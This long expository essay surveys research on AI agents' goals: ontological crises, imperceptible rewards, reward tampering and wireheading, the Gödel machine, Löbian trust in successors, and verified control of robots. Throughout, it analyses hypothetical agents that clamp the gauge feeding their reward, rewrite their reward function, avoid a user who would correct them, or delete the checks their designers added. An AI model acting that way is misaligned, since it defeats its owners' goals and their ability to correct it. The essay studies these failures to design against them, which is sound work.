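Even a successful match may not last, because the agent may replace its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis because the agent's utility function refers to things that its new model may not contain.

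Goals defined over observations avoid the ontological crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent explains them. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the environment, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. U assigns utilities to the states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of U under φ. To find φ, a program looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make each model behave as much like the other as possible. Starting in one model, translating to the other, taking an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the action in the first model. The two models should also predict nearly the same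 observations.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs sent each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which preserves the original goal.

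This is an easy case, because the agent can see the right end. Suppose the corridor also contains a sealed box with either a diamond or coal inside, and nothing the agent can do will reveal which. Swapping "diamond" and "coal" throughout the old model changes none of its predictions. A translation that mixes them up therefore scores exactly as well as the correct one, so translating a goal about the diamond may reverse it.

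De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point for work on the problem, not a solution. It covers only models with finitely many states, and it needs too much computation for large ones.

### Rewards that the agent cannot see

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks which goals about unseen things an agent can learn to pursue. People often have such goals. In Kosoy's example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to a charity that fights malaria in Africa. She may never see the result, but somebody could measure it.

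Kosoy begins with a goal that no agent could learn. An agent has two levers. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent does not know which is which, and it observes the same thing whatever it does. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects an average of ½ per step, while an agent that knew the right lever would get 1. This difference from an agent that knows the environment is called regret, and here it never shrinks because the agent cannot find out which lever is better by trying them.

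Hibbard's formula replaces the reward with the agent's expectation of it. This expected reward is ½ at every step, so the agent loses nothing by that measure, but the actual loss remains.

The trouble comes from assigning different rewards to states that the agent could never tell apart. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies, for every way the agent might act from now on, the probability of every sequence of observations that could follow. If all these probabilities are the same in two situations, the situations are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The diamond and the coal in the sealed box are one instrumental state, and so are two water levels that the agent couldn't distinguish by any action. These rewards are also defined in any model that predicts observations, which avoids de Blanc's crisis.

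She imposes two more conditions on the reward. It must be affine, meaning that if a state behaves like a 30:70 mixture of two others, its reward is the 30:70 average of theirs. The agent could not distinguish such a state from a 30:70 lottery between the other two. The reward must also be continuous, which roughly means that differences that would appear only in the distant future have little effect on it.

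Theorem 1 shows that these rewards are exactly the ones that an experiment can estimate without bias. For any such reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment that is certain to end, and a way to score its outcome between −2 and 2, such that the expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began, though any single score may be wrong. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to end and has a bounded score defines a reward of this kind.

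For the tank, the reward could be the probability that a dipstick lowered now would come out dry above the 90 cm mark. The experiment is to lower the dipstick and score 1 if it is dry above the mark and 0 otherwise.

An experiment may ruin what it measures, as in Kosoy's imagined case of an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and spoil the paperclips. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements work, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it rarely sees what it is pursuing.

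This gives a fairly exact condition for when a reward can penalize tampering. If some later action could reveal that the agent has altered the gauge, then a tank with an altered gauge and a tank with an intact one are different instrumental states, and the designers can give the first a low reward. If no action could reveal it, the two are the same state, and no reward of this kind can distinguish them. But the designers still have to choose the right experiment. If the reward depends only on the dipstick, an agent that coats the dipstick with a water-repellent film gets full reward.

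### What the learning guarantee assumes

Kosoy also proves that an agent can learn to maximise such rewards in a simpler setting, where it sees the full state but does not know what it means. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. The robot sees every ball, bin and colour, but it cannot observe its reward because it does not know whether gold or silver is heavier. It can find out by doing an experiment to determine a ball's weight.

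The learning method alternates between acting on one guess about the environment for a while and running the experiment that estimates the reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the cube root of the time horizon (the number of steps the agent plans for), so halving the bound requires a horizon eight times as long. When the agent can see its reward, the corresponding bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the horizon, so halving it requires a horizon only four times as long.

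The bound (Theorem 2) rests on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in.
- The true environment is drawn from the probability distribution that the agent starts with.
- The experiment's expected length has an upper limit that holds in every state.
- The environment has no traps, meaning mistakes whose cost the agent can never recover.

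The tank violates the first assumption if its gauge can be wrong, and Kosoy left hidden states to later work. It also violates the last assumption if an overflow causes a fire.

The agent's own destruction is also a trap, and because of it some sensible goals are not instrumental rewards. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after it is destroyed, every future in which it is destroyed is the same instrumental state, whether or not the person survives, so the robot cannot use an instrumental reward to judge when the sacrifice is worthwhile. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser who knows the traps could help, but she had not worked out a proof.

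Later work on "monitored" decision problems, in which the agent sees its reward only under certain conditions, finds similar limits. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button. An agent that assumes the best about whatever it has not seen skips the button and takes the nearest coin, which is the small one. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, its rewards are never visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) aims for the best worst-case result when some rewards can never be seen.

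### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

A learnable goal does not by itself stop an agent from tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) looked for designs in which tampering would not help the agent. They drew a diagram of cause and effect, with arrows from the agent's actions through the environment to its reward. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its actions through that thing to its reward, though such a path does not prove that the agent has a reason.

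An agent can tamper with the program that computes its reward (the reward function) or with the information that program receives. For example, a self-driving car tampers with the information if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to make itself appear to be at its destination.

The running example for the reward function is an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a program that mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the program, and an ordinary reward-seeking agent sets it to reward both rocks and diamonds and collects all of them.

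One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But if it foresees that a corrected function will change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function will always control its actions, it neither avoids the user nor changes the program. The user then corrects it and it collects diamonds. This second way of planning works if the reward function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

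Another remedy treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent then has a reason to make the feedback more informative, though it could do this by interrogating the user by force. The agent also needs a rule for how feedback relates to what the user intends. It never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this rule from data, and the designers have to supply it. The rule plays the same role as the 5 cm bound on the gauge.

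The earlier paper *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how learning a goal can go wrong. It describes a chess agent that thinks losing is probably bad (worth −1, with probability 2/3) but possibly good (worth +1, with probability 1/3). The agent can lose on purpose and make its sensor report +1. Only the second possibility fits that report, so the agent would then conclude that losing was the goal all along. Because it foresees this, it values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for continuing a level game.

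Their solution allows an action only if the rewards the agent predicts match its current beliefs about its goal. The agent predicts a reward of +1 with certainty, but its beliefs give +1 a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing is then worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the agent keeps playing. They prove that under this rule the agent gains nothing by faking its reward. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the agent's predictions and beliefs to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. In a small test with 20 states, they established this agreement using only two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. This assumes much less than knowing the sensor is accurate in every state, but somebody still has to check those two states.

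To address tampering with the information, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. With suitable planning, the agent then has no incentive to corrupt its own model. This still requires that the reward function interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Training a model to predict observations does not encourage it to represent the diamonds unless some possible observation depends on them. The requirement about observations is close to Kosoy's condition, although Everitt and colleagues reached it differently.

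They also found that giving the reward function a separate camera, a natural precaution, gives the agent more reason to tamper with that camera. When the agent and its reward function share a camera, blinding it also deprives the agent of information it needs. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would hold back a sufficiently capable agent indefinitely.

### Which goals are well defined and learnable

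For an agent that controls the tank, these results sort possible goals as follows.

| Goal | Is it well defined when the model changes? | Can the agent learn to achieve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gauge reads below 90 cm | Yes | Yes, including by altering the gauge |
| A dipstick lowered now would come out dry above 90 cm | Yes, in any model that predicts the test | Yes, under the assumptions of Kosoy's bound, including by altering the dipstick |
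| The water is below 90 cm | Only if the agent can find the water in its new model | Only as far as some observation would reveal the level |
| A sealed box that nobody can open contains a diamond | Only if the new model still distinguishes diamond from coal | No |
| The water stays below 90 cm after the agent is destroyed | Only if the agent can find the water in its new model | Not from its own observations |

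A designer usually has to choose between a goal about the dipstick reading and a goal about the water itself. The owner means "the water is below 90 cm", but that goal depends on a translation that nobody knows how to guarantee. The dipstick goal needs no translation, and the designer can strengthen it by adding tests, such as weighing the tank or sending a person to look inside. Each test catches some kinds of tampering, so they count as failures when the reward is calculated. But the designer has to anticipate those kinds, while the agent needs to find only one that passes every test.

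## Theory: self-improvement that requires proof

A designer who has settled on a goal may want the system to rewrite its own program so that it pursues the goal better. A rewrite can also make things worse, and one safeguard is to demand a proof first. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked this idea out in detail. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, may change any part of its software, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. (Working systems that borrow the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their rewrites on benchmarks instead.)

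### How the machine works

The machine runs in time steps, from 1 to the end of its lifetime, T. Its state s is a string of bits containing everything in its memory, and Env is the state of its environment. Within s, a clock holds the time, x holds the inputs, y holds the outputs and p holds the software. At the start, p consists of an ordinary program that acts in the environment, possibly poorly, and a program that searches for proofs.

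Schmidhuber's typical utility function is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(t) is a reward input, a number that the machine receives from outside and stores in s. E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution that describes how the environment reacts. μ may be unknown, but it belongs to a known set M of candidates. Utility is therefore the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

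All proofs start from six kinds of axiom. In the table, the examples for environment and uncertainty axioms are invented, and the others follow Schmidhuber.

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | How each operation changes s | The instruction pointer rises by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Reward | Which inputs count as reward, and what actions cost | An input of '11' adds 3 to the total reward |
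| Environment | Which inputs may follow which outputs | After the output "shut", the gauge reading does not rise |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and operations on bits | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 |
| Initial state | What s contains at the start | Bits 7 to 9 are '010' |
| Utility | The function u | The expected sum of future rewards |

The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or propose a new piece of software, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. None of their instructions can insert an invalid step. In phase i of the search, a program with prior probability P gets up to 2ⁱ · P steps, so even an unlikely program eventually gets enough time to finish.

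The searcher is looking for a proof of a "target theorem", which has the form

u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)).

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, *switchprog* takes over just after time t₁, and if it is 0, the machine continues running p. Once the machine has proved that switching has a higher expected utility than continuing, it checks that enough time remains before t₁, sets the bit to 1 and hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite p completely.

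According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any switch made in this way is better than waiting for a later one. He argues that continuing with p also continues the search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes every better rewrite the search would find later. If one of those were worth the wait, the inequality would be false. The left-hand side likewise includes every change the new software will make, so one proof has to cover all later generations.

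The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written down formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its opposite. Consistency is too weak a condition, because the argument needs the axioms to be true. Consistent axioms can be false, and from false axioms the machine can prove that a switch is better when it is worse.

The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system of this kind fails to prove some true statements about arithmetic, and a real machine will run out of time long before it reaches that limit. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much either. This underrates testing, which people use constantly to adopt improvements they can't prove. But he is probably right that some useful proofs are easy. Doubling the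 speed of a subroutine, for example, is almost certainly worth the few steps the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are. Automated provers are also much stronger now than in 2003, which makes proofs easier to find but has no bearing on whether the axioms are true.

### What the proof counts

One of Schmidhuber's reward axioms concerns bits 17 and 18 of the machine's state, written s17:18. He assumes that only external inputs can change these bits. Whenever they equal '11', the total reward rises by 3:

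if s17:18(t₂) = '11', then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3,

where R(t₁, t₂) is the reward accumulated between t₁ and t₂. Because only external inputs can change the bits, the machine can't simply write '11' into its own memory. It can still act on whatever sends the input.

Suppose a Gödel machine controls the water tank and also has a robot arm for maintenance. The owner wants the water level between 80 and 90 cm. A float on the surface drives the gauge, which sends '11' at every step when it reads between 80 and 90. The machine has 1,000 steps left.

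| What the machine does | Steps with input '11' | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its present program for good | 900 | 2,700 |
| Switches to better valve timing for good | 950 | 2,850 |
| Spends 20 steps clamping the float at 85 cm, then does nothing | 980 | 2,940 |

If the float is clamped, the reward stays the same even when the tank overflows or runs dry. The target theorem compares only expected total reward, so it holds for clamping the float unless further search would soon find something even better. If the environment axioms describe how a clamped float affects the gauge, the machine can also prove the theorem.

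Global optimality makes this worse. Suppose the machine first considers a version that uses the better valve timing but deletes the proof searcher, and that the searcher would otherwise find the clamp 10 steps later. Waiting yields about 9 inputs of '11' during those 10 steps, none during the 20 steps of clamping and 970 afterwards, for a reward of 2,937. That is more than the 2,850 from the valve timing, so the target theorem is false for this version and the machine waits for the clamp. The theorem could hold for a version that improved the timing and kept the searcher, but that version would also find the clamp.

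Schmidhuber comes close to describing this himself. He notes that in some "uninteresting environments" the machine maximises reward "by becoming dumb". If the best policy is to repeat one pleasure-giving action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A tank whose float the arm can reach is such an environment, and any plant where the machine can get at the source of its reward probably is too.

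He does protect the utility function. Before the machine could replace it with a "bogus" one that promises huge rewards, he says, it would have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the present function. This resembles the remedy that Everitt and colleagues later analysed, in which an agent judges the future by its current reward function. The clamp gets past this protection because it changes only the inputs and leaves the utility function as it was. The delusion box does the same, and Ring and Orseau noted that a Gödel machine could still use it.

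The problem mostly disappears when the task concerns symbols. One of Schmidhuber's examples is finding a short route through a network that is described to the machine at the start. The designers can define utility by the length of the route stored in memory. The hardware axioms cover that memory, and no sensor is involved.

### Memory contents as theorems

To prove anything about what to do now, the machine needs facts about the present. An instruction called *state2theorem* supplies them by reading a stretch of memory and adding a theorem that records the contents and the time. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and gets the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were '1001' at step 7,775,555. The instruction uses the intervening steps to read the clock and check whether reading the bits might alter them, in which case it does nothing.

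The machine can accept such a theorem by reading its memory, without deriving it from its axioms. This is reasonable as long as the memory works. For error-prone hardware, Schmidhuber suggests a variant in which every theorem holds only with some probability.

Sensor readings become theorems in the same way, because the inputs x are part of s. When the arm has clamped the float, *state2theorem* produces the true theorem that the input register contains 85. This theorem covers only the reading, so the machine has to combine it with an environment axiom to draw a conclusion about the water.

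An input can also contradict the axioms. If the axioms imply that the next input will be '00' and '11' arrives instead, the machine can prove a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems, because an observation does not strictly contradict a prediction that had a probability below 1. But a bad axiom can then remain in place through a long run of surprising inputs, and his design has no step for dropping an axiom that the machine's observations have made implausible.

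### A utility function that mentions the environment

Schmidhuber writes u as a function of both s and Env and allows any formalisable utility function, so the designers do not have to define utility by reward inputs. The tank's owner could define it as the expected number of future steps in which the water itself is between 80 and 90 cm. The target theorem would then be a guarantee about the world, conditional on the axioms. Clamping the float would not by itself increase utility, because utility would no longer depend on the reading.

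The machine now has to prove things about water, and for that it depends on what the designers tell it. The environment axioms that Schmidhuber describes restrict which inputs may follow which outputs. They need not mention water. The designers must therefore add axioms about how the valve affects the water and how the water affects the gauge. Suppose one of these is "the gauge is within 5 cm of the true level at every step", which was true in all of their tests. The machine can then reason as follows:

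1. If the arm clamps the float at 85, the gauge reads 85 at every later step.
2. The gauge is within 5 cm of the true level at every step.
3. So if the arm clamps the float at 85, the water stays between 80 and 90 cm.

Every step of the proof is valid, and the machine clamps the float even though its utility function is about the water. One false axiom has turned the goal back into a goal about readings. If it is also an axiom that the water rises whenever the inlet is open, the axioms contradict each other about any long run with a clamped float and an open inlet, and anything can be proved about such a run. Adding "unless something is holding the float" to the false axiom blocks this plan, but the designers would have to think of every other exception too.

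The machine can learn some things about its environment. If M contains several hypotheses about the gauge, the machine's observations make some of them more probable than others, and Schmidhuber allows M to be as broad as the set of all computable distributions. But the machine considers only hypotheses in M, and it can't distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same inputs for every action it could take. It may also change its axioms, but Schmidhuber's example is replacing or supplementing them with theorems that already follow from them, which adds no information about the world.

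So nothing in the machine tests the assumption that links its readings to the water. The designers could add a check, such as lowering a dipstick once a day to test the gauge, but the machine might well remove it when rewriting itself. The machine's axioms state that the gauge is accurate, which implies that the dipstick can only confirm the gauge's reading. Under these axioms, the check takes time and has no expected benefit, so the machine can prove that deleting it is an improvement. To prevent this, the designers would have to give the machine axioms that allow the gauge to be wrong, or put the check where the machine cannot change it.

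### Proofs about successors

A proof-based agent that replaces itself has to trust the replacement. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied when that trust is possible. A "tiling" agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the basic version, the agent has a goal G and performs an action b only if it has proved b → G, meaning that G will be true if it does b. For the tank, G might be "the water never reaches 100 cm".

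Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must first prove that building it leads to G. A successor is worth building mainly if it will find actions that the present version can't, so the agent generally can't predict everything the successor will do and prove each action safe. It has to rely on a general fact about the successor, for example that the successor also acts only on proofs of G. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) use the title term for an agent's reliable reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

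The "Löbian obstacle" arises here. Both versions write their proofs in a formal system T. Version 1 knows that version 2 performs b only if T proves b → G. To conclude that G will be true, version 1 also needs the premise that b → G is true if T proves it. Because version 1 does not know which b version 2 will choose, it needs this premise for every b that version 2 might choose.

Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, limits what the formal system T can prove about the soundness of its own proofs. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ itself. If T proved this implication for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, true or false. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

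According to the forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, the consequence is that an agent can trust only an agent whose reasoning system is strictly weaker than its own. Version 1 could use T plus the axiom that T's proofs are true, and approve a version 2 that uses only T. Version 2 would need a successor weaker than T. If the engineers start with a stack of 100 such axioms, the agent can rewrite itself 100 times before they run out. The difficulty remains when memory and computing time are limited, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for provers with limited resources.

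The Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle whenever a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, since the machine must then reason about what later proofs will lead to. Schmidhuber considers later changes "fully taken care of" because a target theorem has to account for all of them, but that requirement gives no reason to think such a theorem can be proved.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. Today's version can leave the button to tomorrow's version, which it trusts to achieve the goal. If every later version does the same, nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. According to another forum post, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, some constructions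 avoid both problems, but they are not definitive solutions.

Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real agents would ever base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### What the goal statement refers to

If somebody completely solved the Löbian obstacle, version 1 would approve version 2 after proving that version 2's actions lead to G, version 2 would approve version 3 in the same way, and so on through version 1,000. G is a formula, and whether the term "water level" in it refers to the actual level of the water depends on the axioms that version 1 started with. The proofs don't establish that those axioms are true. If the axioms imply that a clamped gauge is accurate, version 1,000 can still make the same mistake. It will also be better than version 1 at finding plans that satisfy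 the formula without keeping the water in the tank.

The requirement that stops the goal from drifting can also stop a successor from correcting the mistake. Version 4 may accept a successor that drops the axiom about the gauge, because whatever that successor proves will still be true as far as version 4 can tell. It has no such reason to accept a successor that adopts the opposite axiom, "a clamped gauge will sooner or later be wrong by more than 5 cm". Version 4 can prove that this axiom is false, so it has no grounds for trusting conclusions that rest on it.

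A change of theory again raises de Blanc's ontological crises. Someone has to supply a translation between the old model and the new one, and it can be wrong. Proofs can use the translation but can't establish that it is correct, because neither model's axioms contain the other's terms.

These problems arise even without self-reference. The Alignment Forum page *ontology identification* considers an agent with unlimited computing power that does not reflect on itself, meets no similar agents and only has to make diamonds. These assumptions remove the Löbian obstacle and most other difficulties, but it is still hard to write a utility function that identifies diamond in whatever model of the world the agent ends up with. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accordingly has separate sections on realistic world models, Vingean reflection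 and the specification of values. This separation seems right, since progress on trust between versions of an agent does not help specify what G means.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) explains why the usual theory of ideal agents offers little help with world models. Hutter's AIXI solves a problem in which the environment can affect the agent only through the agent's senses. But a real agent is part of its environment, and the environment can change it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) likewise notes that traditional agents have a known functional relationship with their environment. An agent that can clamp its own gauge has no such fixed relationship.

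Soares illustrates the point with a box of ten prizes. The agent may take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open with a very long calculation and take all ten, for a reward of 10. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. The calculation can therefore affect the world through its heat, without being an output. The Gödel machine's axioms cover part of this problem, because they describe its hardware and the resources every instruction uses. However, Schmidhuber describes an environment that responds to the machine's outputs, not to the heat of its processor.

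Soares also asks which set of possible environments is certain to include the real one. Current physics seems computable to any desired precision, but the world once looked Newtonian to scientists, and an agent more capable than its programmers should be able to discover that they were wrong. The Gödel machine's set M must also be certain to include the real environment. If it doesn't include it, the machine can correctly prove that a rewrite is best in every environment in M, and the rewrite may still be a disaster in the real one.

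### Trust based on probabilities

Later work has looked at agents that maximise expected utility instead of demanding proof. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that such agents could trust their successors more easily. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives tiling theorems, described as "mathematical sketches", for these agents. In the paper, a set of properties tiles if an agent that has those properties is not motivated to change them.

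Their agent follows a policy, a table that assigns an action to every possible observation, including memories. Some actions modify the agent by overwriting entries in the table. The simplest theorem assumes "policy fairness", which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy under which a robot rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron, there is another under which it only pretends to do so and afterwards behaves just as the rewired robot would have. By fairness, both policies have the same expected utility. An agent that chooses the best whole table therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Soares's box of prizes violates fairness, because two agents can take the same prizes and give off different amounts of heat.

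Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying, since no powerful agent could work out its entire table at once. Their strongest theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision at a time. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but not what they will be. This theorem requires more assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one entry in the table. The agent must also know (or overestimate) the value of its best future choice without knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

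A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, then no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. For the original result to hold in the long run, though, ε must shrink to zero uniformly over all possible self-modifications as the agent learns. The follow-up does not show that this will happen.

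Moving from proof to probability changes what the agent needs in order to trust itself, but it doesn't change the assumption about sensors. Demski and colleagues state that the probabilities in their theorems represent the agent's own beliefs, not objective facts. Suppose one tank controller believes that a clamped gauge can mislead it, and another is certain that the gauge is always accurate. If both meet the other assumptions, the theorems apply to both, and neither has a reason to change its design. Demski and colleagues also want to apply the same definition of trust to people, by asking whether the humans who build an AI system would have reason to want it to be different. An owner who knew about the clamp would want to modify the second controller, even though that controller would see no reason to change itself.

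## Machine-checked proofs of physical control systems

A Gödel machine's designers would have to write true axioms about any environment the machine might encounter. For a robot in a warehouse, or two aircraft approaching each other, engineers already have good axioms in the equations of motion. They can combine these equations with the control program to prove statements about positions and speeds.

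### Programs combined with differential equations

A moving robot is a hybrid system: its program makes separate decisions, perhaps ten a second, while its position and speed change continuously. The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic to prove things about such systems. It describes the software and the physics together in one "hybrid program", built from these parts:

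| Notation | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| x := 5 | Sets x to 5 |
| x := ∗ | Sets x to any number at all |
| ?F | Continues only if F is true |
| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α∗ | Repeats α any number of times |
| x′ = v & F | Lets x change at rate v for any length of time, as long as F stays true |

The central formula, F → [α]G, means that every run of α that starts in a state where F is true ends in a state where G is true. A run can end at any moment of the motion, so the formula also covers the time between decisions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares the brackets to the "always" of temporal logic, an older notation for reasoning about time. Engineers can use x := ∗ for anything they cannot predict, such as a pedestrian's next step, and the proof must then hold for every value of x.

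Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018) that no algorithm can settle every formula of this kind. People therefore supply the main ideas, and the theorem prover KeYmaera, or its successor KeYmaera X, fills in and checks the steps. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists early uses on lifts, surgical robots, robotic factories and lane controllers for highway traffic.

### The stopping robot

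Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is d and its speed is v. At each decision it either brakes at rate b or, if a test called "safe" succeeds, accelerates at rate A. At most ε seconds pass before the next decision. As a hybrid program:

( (a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε} )∗

The engineer wants to prove that d is always above zero, and has to find a test that makes this true. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b). If the robot accelerates for ε seconds first, it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches speed v + Aε, and it then needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. The total rearranges to

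v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The test passes if d exceeds this distance. With v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the robot covers 0.205 m while speeding up to 2.1 m/s and then 1.1025 m while braking, for a total of about 1.31 m.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is d > v²/(2b), meaning that the robot still has room to brake. While it brakes, d and v²/(2b) both shrink at rate v, so the difference between them stays the same. While it accelerates, the test guarantees that the difference is still positive after ε seconds. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, d stays above zero and the robot never touches the wall.

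This conclusion is about the actual distance. But the controller's test also uses the actual distance, as if the robot had a perfect sensor.

### Adding the sensor's error

Now suppose the robot has a range sensor that is accurate to within 0.1 m. The engineer adds a step at the start of the loop that produces a reading r:

r := ∗; ?(d − 0.1 ≤ r ≤ d + 0.1)

The controller may now use only the reading r. The true distance could be 0.1 m less than r, so the controller must require r to be at least 1.41 m before it accelerates. If it still accelerated at a reading of 1.31 m, the wall could be 1.21 m away, and the robot would then hit it at about 0.6 m/s.

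Because r can be any value in the permitted range at every step, the proof covers the worst possible pattern of errors, including errors that depend on what the robot does. But the question mark discards every run in which the error is larger, so the theorem guarantees nothing if the sensor sticks at 3 m, or if the wall is made of glass and the beam passes through it. The program does at least state the sensor assumption explicitly.

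In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved theorems of this form for robots that drive along curves on a flat floor. They allowed the robot's measured location to differ from its true location by up to Δp, which increases the required distance by Δp. With stationary obstacles and Δp = 0.1 m, their formula also gives 1.41 m. They left errors in the measured distance to future work and expected these to be easier to handle.

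Their other theorems cover other departures from the ideal. For the example robot, the formulas give these distances when only one thing changes at a time:

| What the engineer assumes | Distance needed at a measured 2 m/s |
| --- | --- |
| Everything is exact and obstacles stand still | 1.31 m |
| The location may be wrong by 0.1 m | 1.41 m |
| The speed may be wrong by 0.1 m/s | 1.43 m |
| The brakes may deliver only half their force | 2.41 m |
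| Obstacles may move at up to 1 m/s | 2.46 m |

Each kind of error has its own theorem, and no theorem covers them all together. The theorem about location assumes that the robot's speed and the obstacle's position are known exactly. In the theorem about speed, the controller still checks whether the true speed is zero, on the grounds that a robot should be able to tell when it has stopped. This is a further assumption about a sensor, though a reasonable one for most wheeled robots.

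Some of the assumptions also weaken the conclusion. If obstacles can move, no robot can prevent every collision, so Mitsch and colleagues prove "passive safety", which means the robot is standing still if anything hits it. If the sensors cover only the area in front, the theorem excludes collisions with obstacles that come from outside the field of view. The robot must then be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its path.

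Larger error bounds also slow the robot down. Mitsch and colleagues calculate that a robot with moderate brakes can pass a door frame 25 cm away at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves. By the same formula, a location error of 10 cm reduces this to about 0.45 m/s, and with an error of 25 cm the robot could not start moving. This gives designers a reason to choose an optimistic bound.

The bounds on sensor error come from the sensor's specification or from experiments. Mitsch and colleagues also allow a statistical bound, such as one that covers about 95% of cases, and the guarantee then holds only with some probability. This may be too weak for sensors, because at ten readings a second, an error that occurs in 5% of readings occurs every two seconds on average. Fulton and Platzer argue for covering every possible disturbance, since even an unlikely one may happen at some point in a long drive.

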